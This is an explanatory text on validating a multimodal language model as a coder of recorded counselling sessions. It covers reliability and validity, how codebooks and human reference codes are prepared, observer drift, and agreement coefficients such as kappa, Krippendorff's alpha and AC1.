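# Validating a multimodal language model as a coder of recorded human behaviour

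## What it means to code recorded behaviour, and what agreement between coders shows

Researchers who study how people treat one another often work from recordings of counselling sessions, school lessons, or parents playing with their children. Before they can count or compare anything in a recording, someone has to code it, which means turning it into data. A trained person watches or listens to the recording piece by piece and assigns each piece to a category from a written list. The study's tables, statistical tests and conclusions are all based on this coding.

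For most of the history of coding recorded behaviour, people did the work. Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, could at first code only transcripts. Multimodal models also accept audio, images and video, so a researcher can now give one the recording itself and ask for the codes. Whether those codes deserve trust depends on what makes a human coder's codes trustworthy, and social scientists have a settled way of approaching that question.

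In a hypothetical study, a research team has 400 recorded counselling sessions, each fifty minutes long. Half of the sessions come from counsellors who took a course in listening, and the team wants to know whether these counsellors interrupt their clients less than the others do. It divides every session into one-minute segments and needs a yes-or-no judgement of whether the counsellor interrupts the client in each one. There are 20,000 segments, which would take about 333 hours to watch without rewinding.

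"Interrupts" is a *code*, a category that a coder assigns to a piece of a recording. The one-minute segment is the *unit*, the piece that receives the code. Other studies use single utterances or whole sessions as units, and some let coders mark where a relevant stretch begins and ends, so coders can also disagree about the boundaries. The *codebook* contains the written definitions, rules and examples that tell coders when each code applies. The rules need to cover whether a counsellor interrupts when she murmurs "mm-hm" while the client talks or when she finishes the client's sentence, and what to do if the client stops at second 59 and the counsellor's remark runs into the next segment. A *coder* is whoever or whatever applies the codebook to the units.

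### Where the practice comes from

Communication researchers call this work content analysis, which they developed to study messages. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, list newspaper editorials, television news, advertisements and public speeches among the materials it is used to study. Coders may judge what kind of thing a unit is, how prominent some attribute is within it, or how often something occurs. In the article's worked example, five people read newspaper articles from a random sample of 40 about a local election. Working separately, they rated whether each article made the challenger look like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner.

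Psychologists developed much the same procedure for studying behaviour and called it systematic observation. They might study what a toddler does when the mother leaves the room, or how often a couple criticise each other in a ten-minute argument. An observer with a fixed list of behaviours records which of them occur and when. The counselling study could belong to either tradition, since an interruption is both a feature of a conversation and something one person does to another.

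### Why agreement comes before analysis

Hayes and Krippendorff ask whether data reflect the thing under study, in a way that other people could confirm, or only the quirks of whoever did the coding. Researchers in both traditions share this worry.

Suppose the team splits the work between two coders. Anna codes the 200 sessions from counsellors who attended the course, and Ben codes the other 200. Anna marks an interruption only when the client stops talking, while Ben marks one whenever the two voices overlap. On the same recordings, Anna would mark 6 segments in 100 and Ben 15. Even if the course had no effect, the study would find that counsellors who took it interrupt 60 per cent less than the rest. With some 10,000 segments in each group, the difference would be statistically significant, and nothing in the spreadsheet would show that it came from the coders.

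Assigning the sessions to coders at random would remove the false difference between the groups, but the team would then find interruptions in about 10.5 per cent of segments, a figure that mixes two definitions and so describes no particular behaviour. The team would no longer know what it was analysing, which is one of the harms that Klaus Krippendorff attributes to unreliable data in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a document-coding program. He adds that nobody can observe reliability directly. It becomes apparent only when it fails, so researchers have to infer it beforehand from the agreement of coders who worked independently.

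He explains the purpose of this effort by describing perfect agreement. If the written instructions mean the same thing to everyone, an analyst can work backwards from a code to the behaviour it records. She reads "yes" beside segment 8,412, looks up the definition, and knows what happened in that minute without having seen it. She cannot do this when Anna's and Ben's codes are combined in one column.

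Computational linguists, who use hand-coded texts to train and test their programs, adopted the same rule. Artstein and Poesio write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that anyone who uses hand-coded data, whether to support an empirical claim or to build a model, needs to show that the data are reliable. The practice assumes, as they point out, that data are reliable if coders can be shown to agree on the categories, but this assumption can fail.

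### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of evidence by the errors that each can bring to light.

*Stability* is a coder's agreement with their own earlier coding. Anna codes 200 segments in March and codes them again in June without looking at her earlier answers. If the two sets differ, the cause is tiredness, inattention or a change in how she understands the category. Natural language processing researchers hardly ever report this check on the people who label their data, as *Consistency is Key* (2023) observes, although it would show how consistent the labels are over time. Stability is also the weakest of the three, because Anna could apply a definition of interrupting that no one else shares with perfect consistency for years.

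*Reproducibility*, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, is agreement between different coders. Anna and Ben separately code the same 200 segments using the same codebook. Their disagreements can come from differences in how they read the codebook or the recordings, or from instability, because a coder whose answers change from day to day will also fail to match a colleague.

*Accuracy* is agreement with a standard, a set of codes that the researchers have good reason to regard as correct. Everything that lowers the other two also lowers accuracy, and so do biases that the coders share. If Anna and Ben both tend to excuse interruptions by counsellors who sound kind, researchers can detect this by comparing their codes with the standard, but not by comparing them with each other.

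Krippendorff ranks accuracy above reproducibility and reproducibility above stability, but for practical reasons he calls reproducibility "the reliability measure of choice". Trusted standards for testing accuracy rarely exist, and if one covered all the material, there would be no need to code it again. A standard is therefore useful only for checking small subsamples. For example, a team that hires coders to identify interruptions in 400 counselling sessions does so because it has no list of the true ones. Hayes and Krippendorff likewise call reproducibility "the strongest and most feasible kind to test".

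The test has stricter conditions than many studies allow for. The coders must work separately, guided only by the written instructions. The sample of units must cover the variety of the material, and Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a random or nearly random sample. The coders must also be replaceable, meaning that other researchers could find similarly qualified people elsewhere and get the same data from them.

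Breaking these conditions usually makes agreement look better than it is. Krippendorff warns against coders who are close acquaintances or who have a stake in the outcome, against thorough training that nobody wrote down, and against letting coders talk over hard cases or settle them by consensus. If Anna and Ben decide over lunch that "mm-hm" never counts, they will agree on every "mm-hm" from then on. A third coder in another city, who has only the codebook, will not. The lunch has raised the agreement score and left the codebook exactly as unclear as it was. (How to express agreement as a number, with an allowance for the matches that two coders would reach by chance, is a subject of its own.)

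### Two coders who agree and are both wrong

Suppose the codebook defines an interruption as any moment when the counsellor speaks before the client has finished. Anna and Ben apply this definition exactly, and they mark the same 30 segments out of 100. Someone then listens to those 30 and finds that in 24 the counsellor only murmured "mm-hm" or "right" while the client kept talking. In the other six, the counsellor cut the client off.

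These codes are as reliable as codes can be, and a third coder would produce the same ones next year. But the team wanted to know how often counsellors take the floor from their clients, and four out of five marks are wrong for that purpose. The problem may be worse still, because attentive listeners make murmurs of this sort, so the course in listening could raise the "interruption" score of everyone who took it.

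*Reliability* is the degree to which coding gives the same data regardless of who does it or when. *Validity* is the degree to which the codes capture the intended behaviour. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings from a mercury thermometer stay within 0.1 °C of each other and those from an infrared one within 0.4 °C, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. The example can be extended to validity. If the mercury thermometer's scale were printed two degrees too high, its readings would agree as closely as before but would all be wrong.

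Artstein describes validity as correctness relative to a desired standard, which is close to what Krippendorff calls accuracy and counts as a form of reliability. The difference between validity and accuracy matters when the standard is wrong. If an expert panel had coded the same 100 segments under the same definition, it would have marked the same 30. Anna and Ben would then have scored perfectly for accuracy while still counting murmurs. Accuracy therefore supports validity only to the extent that the standard is valid. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

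### How a multimodal model produces a code

When a model takes over from Anna, the team writes a *prompt*, the text that tells the model what to do. It contains the codebook's definition of "interrupts", probably some examples, and an instruction to answer yes or no. The team sends the model this prompt with the recording of each of the 20,000 segments, one segment at a time. Changing the prompt, the settings or the form of the recording can change the codes, so the term *model coder* covers these as well as the model itself.

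A language model works on *tokens*, small pieces of input that it represents as lists of numbers. In written text, a token is a word or part of a word. Sound and pictures need converting first. *OmniScope* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the system splits a video into still frames and a soundtrack. One component, called an encoder, converts the frames into tokens, and a second encoder converts the sound. Another component then translates both sets of tokens into the numerical form that the language model uses for words, so that the model can process pictures, sound and text together.

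Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how one family of models processes sound and video. The system first converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder condenses every sixteen columns into one token, so each token represents about 160 milliseconds of sound and a one-minute segment yields 375 audio tokens. If the counsellor's voice overlaps the client's for half a second, three or four tokens cover the overlap. The system arranges the audio and video tokens in order of time and adds written timestamps in seconds so that the model can relate the two streams.

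Other systems divide recordings into smaller or larger units. Google's *Audio understanding*, a guide for developers using its Gemini models, gives a rate of 32 tokens per second of sound, or 1,920 a minute. It also notes that Gemini merges multiple audio channels into one, which matters to a team that recorded counsellor and client on separate microphones. Gemini samples video at one frame per second by default. Frames, sound and accompanying information come to roughly 100 tokens a second, or about 6,000 for one segment of the counselling study.

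The model now has a single long sequence made up of the codebook, the recording and the instruction. From this it computes a probability for every token that could come next. "Yes" might receive 0.8 and "no" 0.19, with the remainder spread over everything else. The software selects a token according to these probabilities, and that token is the code. (Many models first generate a stretch of reasoning in the same way, token by token, and the label comes at the end.)

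A researcher can restrict the answers further. The sample prompt in Google's guide requires exactly one emotion for each stretch of speech: happy, sad, angry or neutral. The accompanying code makes the field compulsory and permits no other value. This keeps the data uniform, but a speaker who is plainly embarrassed will be coded as one of the four, and the data will not show that the label fits poorly.

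On 1 September 2026 Google introduced a mode in which Gemini selects which moments of a video to load, at what speed, and whether as frames, sound or transcript, instead of loading every frame at a fixed rate (Doshi and Lučić, 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*). This saves up to 88 per cent of the tokens on long videos. However, the model might code one session from the transcript and the next from the pictures, even under the same prompt. The fixed rate remains the default, and Google recommends it for short clips in which every frame matters.

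### The three tests when the coder is a model

A team can run all three of Krippendorff's comparisons on a multimodal language model. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) offers his agreement coefficient for "measuring instruments" as well as human observers, wherever two or more methods produce data on the same units. It is harder to say what the resulting number is evidence of.

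Researchers differ over what agreement between a model's ratings shows. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) reports that repeated ratings by a model matched exactly 87 per cent of the time, compares this favourably with the usual agreement between human coders, and takes it as a sign that the model measures something real. In Krippendorff's terms, this compares one coder's stability with reproducibility across several coders, and stability is the weaker evidence. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) is more careful, stating that agreement between two model-assisted readings of the same 24 case abstracts is not human intercoder reliability.

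Comparing a model with human coders is more promising, but it is also unclear what the comparison shows. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) measured 46 models against a human "gold standard" and reported the results as inter-rater reliability. This is a test of accuracy if the human codes really are a standard, but closer to a test of reproducibility if they are one more coder's opinion. In the second case Krippendorff's conditions apply, and a model meets them imperfectly. Its training has given it an everyday sense of "interrupt" that no codebook contains and no one can fully document, so the written instructions are never the only influence on its coding.

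On the other hand, the practical case against testing accuracy is much weaker here. Krippendorff set that test aside because a standard for all the material would make the coding unnecessary, but he thought a standard useful for a small subsample. People could carefully code a few hundred segments as that subsample and leave more than 19,000 to the model. Those few hundred codes would come from people like Anna and Ben, however, and would need evidence of their own before they could serve as a standard. Which of the three tests, then, still mean the same thing when the coder is a model, and what must the human codes be like for a match with them to count as evidence?

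## Preparing the codebook and the human reference codes

Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, set out steps for producing reliable human codes. The researchers write the coding instructions and train the coders. They first check agreement informally on a few units, ideally from outside the sample. They then test it formally twice, in a pilot of about 30 units and on a representative part of the material during the main coding. In both formal tests the coders work alone, and if possible the researchers are not among them. The researchers settle disagreements only after calculating agreement.

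Lombard and colleagues wrote the guidelines after coding 200 content analyses from 1994 to 1998. Only 137 reported anything about reliability. Of those, 86 per cent did not report how much training the coders had needed, and 74 per cent did not report how the researchers had resolved disagreements. Evaluations of language models often have the same gaps. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* notes that several evaluations compare a model with human codes without reporting how well the humans agreed with each other beforehand.

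### Units and a first codebook

The counselling team has already chosen one-minute segments. This avoids what Neadle, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2025) call the granularity problem in *BRAVO*, a workflow for checking the coding of behavioural video. Coders who mark the boundaries themselves can see the same behaviour and still score low agreement, because one may start timing when a hand first brushes an object and the other at the next, firmer touch. With fixed segments, Anna and Ben only answer yes or no, but the team needs a rule for behaviour that crosses from one segment into the next. It decides that an interruption belongs to the segment in which the counsellor starts to speak. It also plays the coders the ten seconds before each segment, so that they know who was already speaking.

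For each code, the first draft of the codebook gives a definition, some clear cases and, more usefully, some near misses with the right answer and the reason for it. Two people then code a small batch separately, compare their answers and rewrite the parts of the codebook that caused trouble. Lombard and colleagues did this with their own coding instructions, starting with six articles and repeating the exercise several times before their pilot test. The coders are meant to discuss their answers at this stage, provided that they record whatever they settle in the codebook. When Anna and Ben find that they treat "mm-hm" differently, they add a rule that a murmur does not count if the client keeps talking. The next batch must consist of new segments, because agreement on the old ones would only show that both coders remember their discussion.

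### Training coders, and what happens when the checking stops

In a typical training session, the trainer plays a recording, stops to replay difficult passages, and discusses the coder's answers. The coder then codes more recordings alone, and the trainer scores the results against codes the researchers prepared in advance. Training ends when the coder reaches a target level of agreement. Many observational studies once stopped measuring agreement at this point, and in the early 1970s a group of psychologists tested whether it was safe to do so.

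*Reliability assessment of observation data* (Reid, 1970) compared observers' accuracy when they knew someone was checking it with their accuracy when they believed nobody could. Every observer was less accurate in the second condition. Accuracy fell by an average of 25 percentage points from the end of training to the first day of secret checking. The observers used a complicated code with 33 categories after a median of six hours of training, so inexperience might explain the result.

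Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, used a simpler code and varied what observers expected about checks on their work. Eighteen students coded an hour of video of three mothers and their four children, in twelve daily sessions that each covered five minutes of tape. Each student trained until they had matched the prepared codes at least 70 per cent of the time on two days running. The experimenters then scored every student's work every day, but they told six students that nobody would check it any more, six that someone would later check a random fifth of their sheets, and six to expect checks on days announced in advance.

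Agreement with the prepared codes fell in all three groups, from 81 per cent overall in the last training session to 65 per cent in the first session of data collection. Warning students about random checks made no significant difference. Students who were told when checks would happen had higher agreement on those days than on the days before and after. Everyone saw the segments in the same order, so harder segments might explain part of the initial fall, and agreement did tend to be lower when the behaviour was more varied. But the other two groups coded the same segments on the announced days and their agreement did not rise, which suggests that the announcement had an effect.

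Reid and DeMaster, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, found larger swings in agreement among observers who watched preschool children live. Their first study had only one pair of observers, who trained for three weeks and reached 82 per cent agreement. The researchers then told the pair that they would be watching different children and that no one could check them, but secretly had them watch the same child for the last fifteen minutes of each day. Agreement was 27 per cent on the first day and never rose above 42 per cent over the next nine. In the second study, two pairs who expected announced checks averaged between 57 and 66 per cent on ordinary days, compared with 76 and 72 per cent on the two check days. Partway through, all four observers happened to attend a lecture that described Reid's earlier deception. Their agreement was close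 to the training target that afternoon but dropped again the next day.

Carelessness is one explanation for this, but observers also adjust their definitions to suit whoever is checking them. Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973), in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, had two assessors check the same observers, with each assessor using a slightly different version of the code. When the observers knew which assessor was checking them, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other. When they were checked secretly, they agreed much less with both and recorded disruptive behaviour less often than either assessor did. A study that relied on those codes would have underestimated how disruptive the children were.

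Researchers call this observer drift, although Taplin and Reid describe a sudden drop followed by a fairly steady level. The experiments used few observers and mostly elaborate codes, and later work does not always find a decline. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* reports minimal change over nine months of coding. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* reports that practitioners' ratings of clinical severity still correlated highly with the correct answers one and three years after training. However, those correlations come from recertification exercises, and the practitioners presumably knew they were being tested.

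Hidden checks on coders were awkward when observers watched live children, but they are easier with recordings because the software that hands out the segments can give some of them to both Anna and Ben without marking which ones. In fairness, the team should tell both coders at the outset that this will happen, but Taplin and Reid's random-check group shows that the warning alone cannot be relied on to keep standards up. The team also has to calculate agreement on the hidden overlaps every week or so. If it has fallen, the coders go back to the training material and then recode whatever they did since the last good check. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* describes using a stability check on a video coding tool to decide whether coders need retraining. Taplin and Reid also suggest, but did not test, training observers well past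 the required level so that a drop of the usual size still leaves them above it.

### Measuring agreement before anyone discusses it

When the coders have finished the segments for the formal test, the team calculates agreement from their codes without changing any. Suppose Anna and Ben differ on 40 of 400 segments, then discuss all 40 and settle on an answer for each. Recalculated agreement would be 100 per cent however bad the codebook was. It would also hide why they settled, which may be that Ben deferred to Anna because she has been there longer. Neadle and colleagues rule out this practice because it raises reliability at the expense of validity. Yet 15 of the 137 articles that Lombard and colleagues examined stated that coders had discussed particular units while coding the reliability sample.

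Neadle and colleagues use the phrase "coders' degrees of freedom" for the many small, mostly unreported choices that researchers make when preparing a reliability test. The main coder might pick clear examples for the second coder, or pick only clips in which the behaviour occurs, so that the second coder can guess that it is always present. The second coder is often a student from the same laboratory who has heard in meetings what the researchers hope to find. If agreement is poor, the researchers might try again with new clips or a different coder. They can also hide a badly coded category by reporting a single figure for the whole codebook.

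The workflow rules out each of these choices. The researchers select clips at random, add an equal number in which the behaviour does not occur, mix the two sets and label each clip with an uninformative number. The second coder does not know the study's aims and receives only the clips, the coding sheet, the codebook and a warning that some clips may not show the behaviour, without being told how many. The researchers calculate agreement separately for every variable in the analysis. If agreement is too low, they revise the codebook, the main coder recodes everything, and a new second coder receives a new set of clips. Neadle and colleagues support this advice with reasoning and with simulated data about imaginary apes, so it is still unknown how much each shortcut inflates agreement among real coders. However, all of the shortcuts take little effort to avoid, and a reader cannot detect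 them afterwards.

Once the team has recorded the agreement figure, it can settle the 40 disagreements. Lombard and colleagues accept several methods: choosing one coder's answer at random, taking a majority vote among an odd number of coders, asking an expert to decide, or discussing each case. For reference codes, an expert has an advantage over random choice, which would copy coders' mistakes into the reference codes. In the humanitarian study, two coders disagreed on the main need in 5.3 per cent of 150 transcripts, which gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.938. A lead researcher then read each disputed transcript beside both coders' written reasons and decided. The counselling team should do the same, without looking at any model output. It should also keep Anna's and Ben's original answers on file, because a model can look better or worse depending on whether the team compares it with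 the settled codes or the individual ones.

### Which segments people should code

A random sample is the simplest defensible choice, because its results apply to the whole collection, within sampling error. But it is inefficient when the behaviour is rare. If the counsellor interrupts in about 6 per cent of segments, 400 random segments will contain only about 24 interruptions, which is too few to estimate well how many interruptions a model misses.

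The team can instead screen the segments first with a crude tool, such as a program that detects overlapping speech, and then sample a larger share of the segments it flags. Suppose the tool screens 16,000 segments and flags 1,600. The team draws 200 at random from the flagged segments and 200 from the rest, shuffles them and gives all 400 to Anna and Ben. The team then weights each coded segment by the number of segments it represents.

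| | Flagged by the screen | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Segments in the collection | 1,600 | 14,400 |
| Segments that people code | 200 | 200 |
| Weight of each coded segment | 8 | 72 |
| Interruptions that people find | 100 | 2 |
| Estimated interruptions in the collection | 800 | 144 |

Without the weights, interruptions appear to occur in 102 of 400 segments (25.5 per cent), but the weighted estimate is 944 in 16,000 (5.9 per cent). The weights matter just as much when the team scores the model. If the model finds 90 of the 100 interruptions in flagged segments and neither of the two in unflagged segments, it seems to catch 88 per cent of all interruptions, but the weighted figure is 720 of 944, or 76 per cent.

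That estimate is fragile, because each of the two missed interruptions stands for 72. If people had found one in the unflagged sample instead of two, the weighted figure would have been 83 per cent, and if they had found three, it would have been 71. When an estimate depends this much on a couple of segments, the team should code more from the unflagged group. It should never drop that group to save time, because people who code only what a screen or a model has flagged cannot find the interruptions it missed.

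The team also has to keep the segments it uses for writing the prompt separate from those it uses for the final test. Writing a prompt involves trying a version, looking at the mistakes and trying another, and each round fits the wording more closely to those particular segments. Picking the prompt with the best score also favours prompts that did well by luck. Suppose ten prompts would each get 85 per cent of segments right in the long run, and the team tries all ten on 100 segments. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the ten would score about 90 per cent by chance alone. In practice the errors overlap and the gain is smaller, but the best prompt's score still tends to overstate its accuracy.

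Dividing the material by session is safer than dividing it by segment, because two neighbouring minutes share the same voices and microphone, and often the same quarrel. If a counsellor appears in several sessions, all of them should go on the same side of the split. The counselling team might set aside 80 randomly chosen sessions for piloting the codebook, training coders and developing the prompt. It then draws the 400 test segments from the other 320 sessions, which contain the 16,000 segments in the table, and runs the finished prompt on them once. If the team changes the prompt because it dislikes the result, those 400 become development segments and it needs new ones for the test. Different people should write the prompt and make the reference codes. In the humanitarian study, the coders who made the reference codes took no part in writing the prompts, so they had no chance to favour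 answers that a prompt was likely to produce.

### Keeping the model's answers out of sight

Coding 400 segments from scratch is slow, so Anna and Ben may want to correct the model's codes instead. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the codes in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from two collections of recorded community conversations, one of which used 20 themes about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label was kept if at least three chose it. Some people saw only the excerpt, while others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, either as text beneath the excerpt or already highlighted on the form.

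Of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned, 40 per cent were also chosen by a majority of the people who worked unaided. Among people who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure was between 81 and 87 per cent, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The agreement was also measured with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had read its suggestions.

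The suggestions also made the humans look more reliable. All five people agreed on 8 per cent of the suggested labels when they worked unaided, and on 38 per cent when the form highlighted the labels for them. A team that used such codes as its standard would therefore see good agreement among its coders and between the coders and its model, but much of that agreement would come from the suggestions. The suggestions also changed which labels people applied. Most coders found "basing decisions on data" in 19 of the 200 excerpts when they had read the suggestions, compared with four when they worked unaided. The suggestions did not save time, although people who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were.

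The themes were open to interpretation and the labellers were not specialists, so perhaps GPT-4's labels were sometimes right and corrected their mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key to settle this. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did have one in *Bias in the Loop*, because they planted the errors that reviewers were meant to find. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Reviewers caught 82 per cent of garbled numbers, about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, and 31 per cent of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the written rules for what counts as a valid figure. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and a bonus for accuracy did not help.

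That experiment shows which of a model's mistakes human reviewers leave uncorrected, but not how many mistakes people would have made alone, because every participant saw a suggestion. A model that codes every "mm-hm" as an interruption is misapplying a rule, and reviewers mostly let that sort of error through.

People should produce the reference codes before they see the model's answers, if they see them at all. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), however, two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, and agreement between them and with the model ranged from 70 to 80 per cent. The researchers then had the annotators work without seeing the labels, but showed them the model's labels again for the remaining 160 texts. Agreement measured while annotators can see the model's labels is not an independent test of the model.

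### A codebook in a new medium

A codebook that worked well in someone else's study may not work on different material. TalkMoves lists things that teachers and pupils do in classroom discussion, such as "pressing for accuracy" or "making a claim". In *Does the TalkMoves Codebook Generalize to One-on-One Tutoring and Multimodal Interaction?* (2026), Luca Focsan, Abijuru Kamikazi and colleagues had two experienced teachers apply it to one-to-one mathematics tutoring. The coders practised, met for an hour to align their interpretations, and then separately coded new sessions. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.96 on audio sessions and 0.59 on multimodal ones. For the multimodal sessions, they watched no video and worked from a transcript of the speech interleaved with a written log of what the student typed and clicked.

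The large gap between the kappas for audio (0.96) and multimodal sessions (0.59) rests on very little data. Each medium supplied two sessions and 200 utterances, and in the audio sessions the coders applied TalkMoves codes to only about 26 utterances. Five codes occurred in those sessions, an average of about five utterances per code. The 0.96 is the plain average of five kappas, four of which are 1. The 0.59 is the average of six, including a 0 for "restating", the value kappa takes when one coder uses a code and the other never does. Without that 0, the average would be 0.71. Luca Focsan and colleagues also give 0.69 for written chat, but the seven kappas they list for chat average 0.49. Since the audio and multimodal figures come from different sessions, the gap between them could also be due to differences between tutors rather than media.

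The direction of the result is still believable, because four of the five codes that occurred in both media had lower agreement in the multimodal sessions and the fifth was unchanged. An extract from the coding sheet suggests a reason for the lower agreement. The tutor tells the student to write a number as 3.5, the student types it, and the coder marks the keystrokes as "making a claim". TalkMoves was developed from spoken discussion, and a second coder could reasonably think that typing a dictated number is not a claim.

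The counselling codebook could fail in the same way. A counsellor who speaks after a client's unfinished sentence appears to interrupt when the coder reads a transcript, but the video may show that the client trailed off and looked up for help. The team should therefore pilot the codebook and measure agreement on material in the form that the human coders will use, even if an earlier study reported excellent agreement on transcripts.

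### Rewriting definitions for a model

By the end of training, Anna and Ben know a good deal that the codebook leaves out. They have heard the trainer hesitate over certain clips, and they know what the study means by "the client has finished". A model has only the prompt and the everyday meaning of "finished". According to the humanitarian study's summary, Dunivin (2025) therefore argues for rewriting definitions for the model, replacing what trained coders would infer with explicit rules for telling similar cases apart, and for using a prompt that has the model give its reasons before it chooses a code. With this approach, the model followed the codebook more faithfully.

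The humanitarian study instead gave its models the same wording as its human coders. That wording already included rules for hard cases. For example, if someone could not get medical treatment because of discrimination, the right code was "inclusivity", even if the speaker only implied the discrimination. Of the 46 model configurations, 32 reached an alpha of at least 0.80 against the reference codes. This shows that models sometimes do not need a separate version of the codebook, but the transcripts were short and artificial, so shared wording may not be enough for recorded conversation.

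The agreement between Anna and Ben is evidence about the definition they used, not necessarily about a rewritten one. Suppose the team changes "the counsellor takes the floor before the client has finished" to "the counsellor speaks while the client is speaking, and the client stops within two seconds". The new rule is easier to apply mechanically, but it excludes cases where the client keeps talking for three seconds before giving up, or where the counsellor starts speaking during a pause in the middle of the client's sentence. If the model then disagrees with the reference codes on those segments, the rewriting is at fault, and a better model would repeat the error because it would follow the new rule more exactly.

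The team can check for this by giving the rewritten definition, along with development segments that already have reference codes, to a trained coder who has not seen the original. If the new codes match the old ones about as well as Anna's match Ben's, the two wordings mean nearly the same thing in practice. If they do not, the mismatches show which rule has shifted. It is often better to move the new rules into the main codebook and have people and model work from one text. Anna and Ben would then have to recode the reference segments, but their agreement would be measured on the same wording that the model receives.

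## Calculating agreement and choosing a threshold

Suppose Anna and Ben have separately coded 200 randomly chosen segments and have not yet discussed or changed any answers. Their codes fit into a small table.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: yes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Anna: no | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of segments on which the two coders gave the same answer, (16 + 176) / 200, or 0.96. This figure includes agreement by chance. Lombard and colleagues point out that two people who do not know what they are looking for will agree on half of all yes-or-no answers. Chance agreement is higher still when the behaviour is rare. Two coders who each said yes to a random tenth of the segments would agree on 82 per cent of them, almost always because both had said no. The 0.96 should therefore be compared with 0.82 rather than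 zero.

### Correcting for chance

*Cohen's kappa* makes this comparison for two coders. It estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each answer. Anna and Ben each say yes to 0.10 of the segments. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say yes to 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the segments and both would say no to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, which makes 0.82 in all. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the coders covered:

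kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.78

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Anna and Ben disagree on 8 of 200 segments, so observed disagreement is 0.04. Expected disagreement is the probability that two codes differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all 400 of their codes (40 yeses and 360 noes). This is 2 × 40 × 360 / (400 × 399), or about 0.18. Alpha is then 1 − 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.78 again.

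The two coefficients differ because kappa uses each coder's own rate of saying yes, while alpha pools both coders' codes. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa therefore discounts part of the disagreement between coders who use a category at different rates. The difference is usually small in practice. If Anna marks 6 segments in 100 and Ben marks the same 6 and 9 others, kappa is 0.53 and alpha is 0.52. Artstein and Poesio had to experiment a lot to construct a table in which kappa was just above 0.80 and Scott's pi, a close relative of alpha, was just below. They still recommend pi or alpha for reliability. Most studies have two coders on a small subset and one coder on everything else, so researchers need to know how well the procedure would work with any trained coder, not only this pair. Alpha approaches pi as the sample grows, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey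 of agreement measures, describes alpha as equivalent to kappa for two coders with complete data.

*Gwet's AC1*, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. It supposes that coders guess on some units only, and that two people guessing between two answers agree half the time. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, explain how the formula estimates the amount of guessing. It multiplies the share of yeses by the share of noes and divides the result by 0.25, the largest value that this product can take. Here that is 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.25 = 0.36. Half of 0.36 is 0.18, the chance agreement, and so

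AC1 = (0.96 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.95

The same 200 pairs of answers thus give 0.78 or 0.95, depending on what one believes about chance.

### Matching the coefficient to the data

Basic kappa handles two coders and unordered categories. Alpha also handles more coders and units that some coders skipped. It works with ordered or numerical codes too, because the researcher can choose how heavily each kind of disagreement counts. This choice can change the result substantially. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, alpha was 0.48 with every disagreement counted equally and 0.76 with the ratings treated as ranks, because most of the readers who disagreed were only one step apart.

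For counts and scores, such as the number of interruptions in a session, many researchers use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions rather than from differences between coders or random error. The researcher has to choose a version. An absolute-agreement ICC falls if Ben's totals are always two higher than Anna's, but a consistency ICC does not. A single-coder ICC applies to one coder's scores, while an average ICC, which is usually higher, applies to the mean of several coders' scores. If Anna alone will code most of the sessions, the team needs the single-coder, absolute-agreement version, which James lists as ICC(2,1).

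| Data | Suitable coefficient | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or unordered categories, two coders | Alpha or kappa | Both fall when a category is rare |
| The same, with more coders or with gaps | Alpha | Units with only one code do not count |
| Ordered ratings | Ordinal alpha, or weighted kappa for two coders | Results depend on the weights |
| Counts or scores | Absolute-agreement ICC or interval alpha | Both fall when the sessions are much alike |
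| Stretches with coder-chosen boundaries | Alpha for unitizing, or gamma | No established scale for gamma |

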